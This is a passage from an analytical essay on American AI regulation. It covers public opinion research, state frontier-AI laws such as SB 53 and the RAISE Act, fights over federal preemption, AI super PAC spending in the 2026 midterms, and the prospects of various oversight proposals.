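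Gilens and Page also estimated what middle-income and affluent Americans thought of each change, and which side the major interest groups took. On its own, middle-income opinion strongly predicted policy, with a coefficient of 0.64. In a model that included all three, its coefficient fell to 0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens get what they want mostly when richer people or organized groups want it too.

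Critics accept that popular changes often fail but doubt that the influence of the rich is the reason. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same policies, so their influence is hard to separate. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time. Omar Bashir found in 2015 that the original model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and that it could fail to detect ordinary people's influence even in simulated data that included it.

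For AI, the class divide is probably not the main obstacle. In the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, people with higher incomes tended to be more supportive of regulation. Interest groups are also split, since some AI companies want binding rules and others are spending money to prevent them. But keeping existing policy is still generally easier than changing it, and that advantage is large enough to stop most bills.

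### The thermostat

Christopher Wlezien, one of those critics, had earlier proposed that public opinion works like a thermostat. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), he argued that when people tell a pollster they want more of something, they are comparing the policy they would like with the policy they think they have:

demand for more = preferred policy − current policy.

When government does more, public demand for further action should fall, even if nobody's preferred level of action has changed. Wlezien found this pattern in American polls on defense and social spending.

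Suppose people would like AI rules at 7 on a ten-point scale of strictness and think the current level is 2. A modest law that moves policy to 4 narrows the gap from 5 points to 3, and fewer people will tell pollsters that the government is doing too little. A weak law could therefore remove much of the pressure for a strong one, which gives companies that expect some regulation a reason to support a mild version early.

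Nobody has tested the model on American AI policy, though some evidence fits it. In a German study by Cremaschi and colleagues, support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. In the United States, where Congress had passed no such rules, the share saying government had done too little rose from 65% in Annenberg's spring survey to 76% in the October survey that Millman reports. Among Republicans it rose from 53% to 68%. A different pollster ran the October survey, which may explain part of the rise.

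The thermostatic effect also depends on people noticing what government does. If few voters have heard of a state AI law, it won't reduce public demand for another one.

### How much AI matters to voters

Politicians respond to how many votes an issue would win or lose them, and that can favor the side with less support in polls. Suppose 70,000 voters in a district favor safety testing and 20,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would switch candidates over it, a politician who backs a bill requiring testing gains 700 votes and loses 1,000.

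In 2026 polls, very few Americans named AI as the top issue. Echelon Insights (2026) found in June that 1% of voters called it the biggest issue facing the country and 3% the second biggest, compared with a combined 46% for cost of living. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found in May that 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts said AI should be Congress's top priority. Navigator hadn't listed AI as an option in earlier rounds. In the September poll for Alex Bores's organization, AI came last of 13 issues.

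These lists probably understate AI's influence. Someone furious that a data center is raising their power bill may well choose "cost of living," and someone afraid of being replaced by AI may choose "jobs." But these voters are unlikely to judge a candidate by their position on testing frontier models.

It is hard to say whether AI became more important to voters by November, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question before the summer and again at the election. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. The poll sampled about 80,000 voters (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026), so sampling error is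 not a concern. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls were also most concerned about the economy.

AI may have risen from 1% to several percent without showing up in those headlines. A few percent would be enough to decide close races, but nothing suggests that AI became one of the main reasons people voted. In March, *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) predicted that AI would grow into a national issue. The prediction was partly right, since voters restricted data centers almost everywhere they could. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue.

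### What officials think

Congressional staff seem to judge voters' priorities correctly. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centers, with almost no difference between the parties, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. A staffer who thinks AI is not a top issue for voters has little reason to spend a member's time on an AI bill, even a popular one.

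Evidence on what officials themselves want is older. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 in spring 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases among both Republicans (43% to 68%) and Democrats (75% to 84%). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and public concern about AI rose similarly over the same period.

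That survey shows that officials' views can change quickly when the technology does, and that Republican officials aren't permanently opposed to regulation. But it is a poor guide to Congress in 2026, because it predates Trump's return and left out state and federal officials. Most of the local officials (57%) also thought they were unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them.

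Some Republican governors have since supported state regulation. Besides DeSantis, CTech quotes Utah's Spencer Cox, who said that "regulation should be left to the states," and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who called for stronger protections. These governors talk mostly about children and chatbots, so they may not support rules on frontier AI.

### Who may regulate

Since Congress has passed no general AI law, the main fight has been over preemption of state laws. Its supporters have tried several routes:

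| Date | Attempt | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | In force, but an order can't repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | Three-year freeze in a bipartisan House draft | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
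| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law overrides some state AI rules | Still a proposal |

Trump signed the executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. These details come from Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC here is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, not the Chicago energy institute with the same initials. The privacy group's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

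Butler's argument seems right, but a lawsuit can change a state's behavior before any judge rules. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before either case was decided, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Butler's group objected that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law since signing it, so the lawsuits probably weren't the only cause.

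In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, and half would let states regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. So about two thirds would accept an end to state authority, either now or once a federal law exists. Another 20% would let states set their own rules with no time limit, and 14% weren't sure. Voters reject taking power from the states without replacing it, which is what the 2025 moratorium would have done. The poll doesn't show that they would reject a strong federal law that replaced state ones, and it didn't ask what should happen if the federal law were weaker.

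Americans have accepted this kind of replacement before. The 2016 federal law on GM food replaced Vermont's labeling requirement with a milder one, and it drew little lasting protest.

### The laws that passed

California and New York have the two main American laws on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, just over a week after Trump's order.

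| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must publish one and follow it | Must publish one and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
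| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outside testing before release | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, and New York's law creates an office to oversee developers. Both laws let the state punish a company that breaks its own safety plan. But neither requires anyone outside the company to test its models, so they provide only part of the oversight that most poll questions describe.

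Public opinion helped make these laws possible but didn't decide what went into them. Newsom vetoed the stronger SB 1047 in 2024 and later signed SB 53. Polls found majorities in favor both times, so opinion can't explain why he rejected one and signed the other. The bill itself had changed. SB 1047 would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, and most of the industry fought it. SB 53 followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened, relied mainly on disclosure, and had Anthropic's endorsement. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits before passing it.

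New York's bill shrank in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. Large majorities in polls helped keep both bills alive but did little to protect the provisions companies disliked most. That result fits Gilens and Page's argument, but it also fits the view that voters rarely follow the details of a bill.

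### Money and the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a major donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave it $1 million.

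AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to writer Molly White's tracker. The $250 million figure in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, whose candidates included Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a total of $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those two figures. By either total, the race took about two fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries.

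Bores finished second in the crowded primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher (CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026)), who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have hurt Bores, but it didn't elect an opponent of regulation. Because the two leading candidates broadly agreed on AI, the result doesn't show that voters punished Bores for the RAISE Act. Public First's side spent nearly twice as much and lost, so money doesn't explain the outcome well. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

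After that, the AI networks mostly stayed out of close races. Writing a few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the committees had realized how unpopular AI was. The AI committees may also have followed a strategy that White describes among crypto committees, which spread money among candidates who are certain to win. This earns goodwill in Congress and makes the committees look powerful.

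Their largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans with money from either network lost.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. It probably did help in some places, but Republicans backed by pro-regulation money also lost, which suggests that they lost mainly because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own communities, but that doesn't show how many chose a candidate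 for that reason.

Super PACs influence Congress partly by making members afraid of being the next target. The AI industry's super PACs won few impressive victories in the midterms, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. These results suggest that members who would like to vote for a safety bill have less reason to worry about Leading the Future than they did a year ago, although the network still has over $20 million and can raise more.

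### Federal proposals after the election

The leading federal bill is a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

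Their current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption," in which the federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is stricter.

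Other bills are much further from passing, including the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill on data centers. All of them will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Dario Amodei proposed a more demanding plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside their labs. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

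Public support varies across the plan's components. Many polls have found majorities for outside testing. The power to block training is more like the proposals to stop, which lose support when people can choose something milder. Pollsters have rarely asked about a waiting period. If Chinese developers didn't wait, the delay could use up as much as half of the American lead that Sacks estimates.

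Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture," according to Axios. The White House prefers voluntary promises. *Georgians want government to regulate AI* (Donastorg, 2026) reports that in late September, Trump and leaders from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord under which the companies will, in Trump's words, "self-police." Two weeks later, the same newspaper's poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia found that nearly seven in ten, including 61% of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

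### Which forms of oversight could pass

A proposal needs more than popularity to become law. Democrats will control Congress from January, but most bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

| Form of oversight | Public support | Political record | Prospects before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Rarely polled alone, but no sign of opposition | Law in California and New York | Good in states, fair in Congress |
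| Independent testing or audits | Large majorities in both parties | In the June House draft, but dropped from SB 53 | Fair in some states, uncertain in Congress |
| Government power to block a release or training run | Majorities for formal review before release, less clear for training | Dropped from the RAISE Act | Poor in Congress |
| A halt to more powerful systems | 21% to 30% when milder options are available | No law | Very poor |

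Disclosure requirements are the most likely to become law because they have already passed twice and the largest companies now have to disclose anyway. Testing requirements have stronger support in polls, but there is less other evidence that they will become law. Voters of both parties want testing even when a question mentions slower innovation, but lawmakers in two Democratic states left it out, and no candidate has yet clearly won or lost an election over it. A serious accident could quickly improve its chances, and so could a president who asked Republican lawmakers to support testing, since their voters already do.

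Outside testing might be most likely to become law as part of a trade. Companies want one national rulebook more than anything else from Congress, and half of voters would let states regulate only until Congress acts. A law that combined real outside testing with limits on state rules could offer something to both sides. The June draft was a version of this trade, and it failed mainly over its freeze on state laws. Trahan's floor would remove that objection, but companies would still face stricter rules in California or New York, so they would have much less reason to accept testing.
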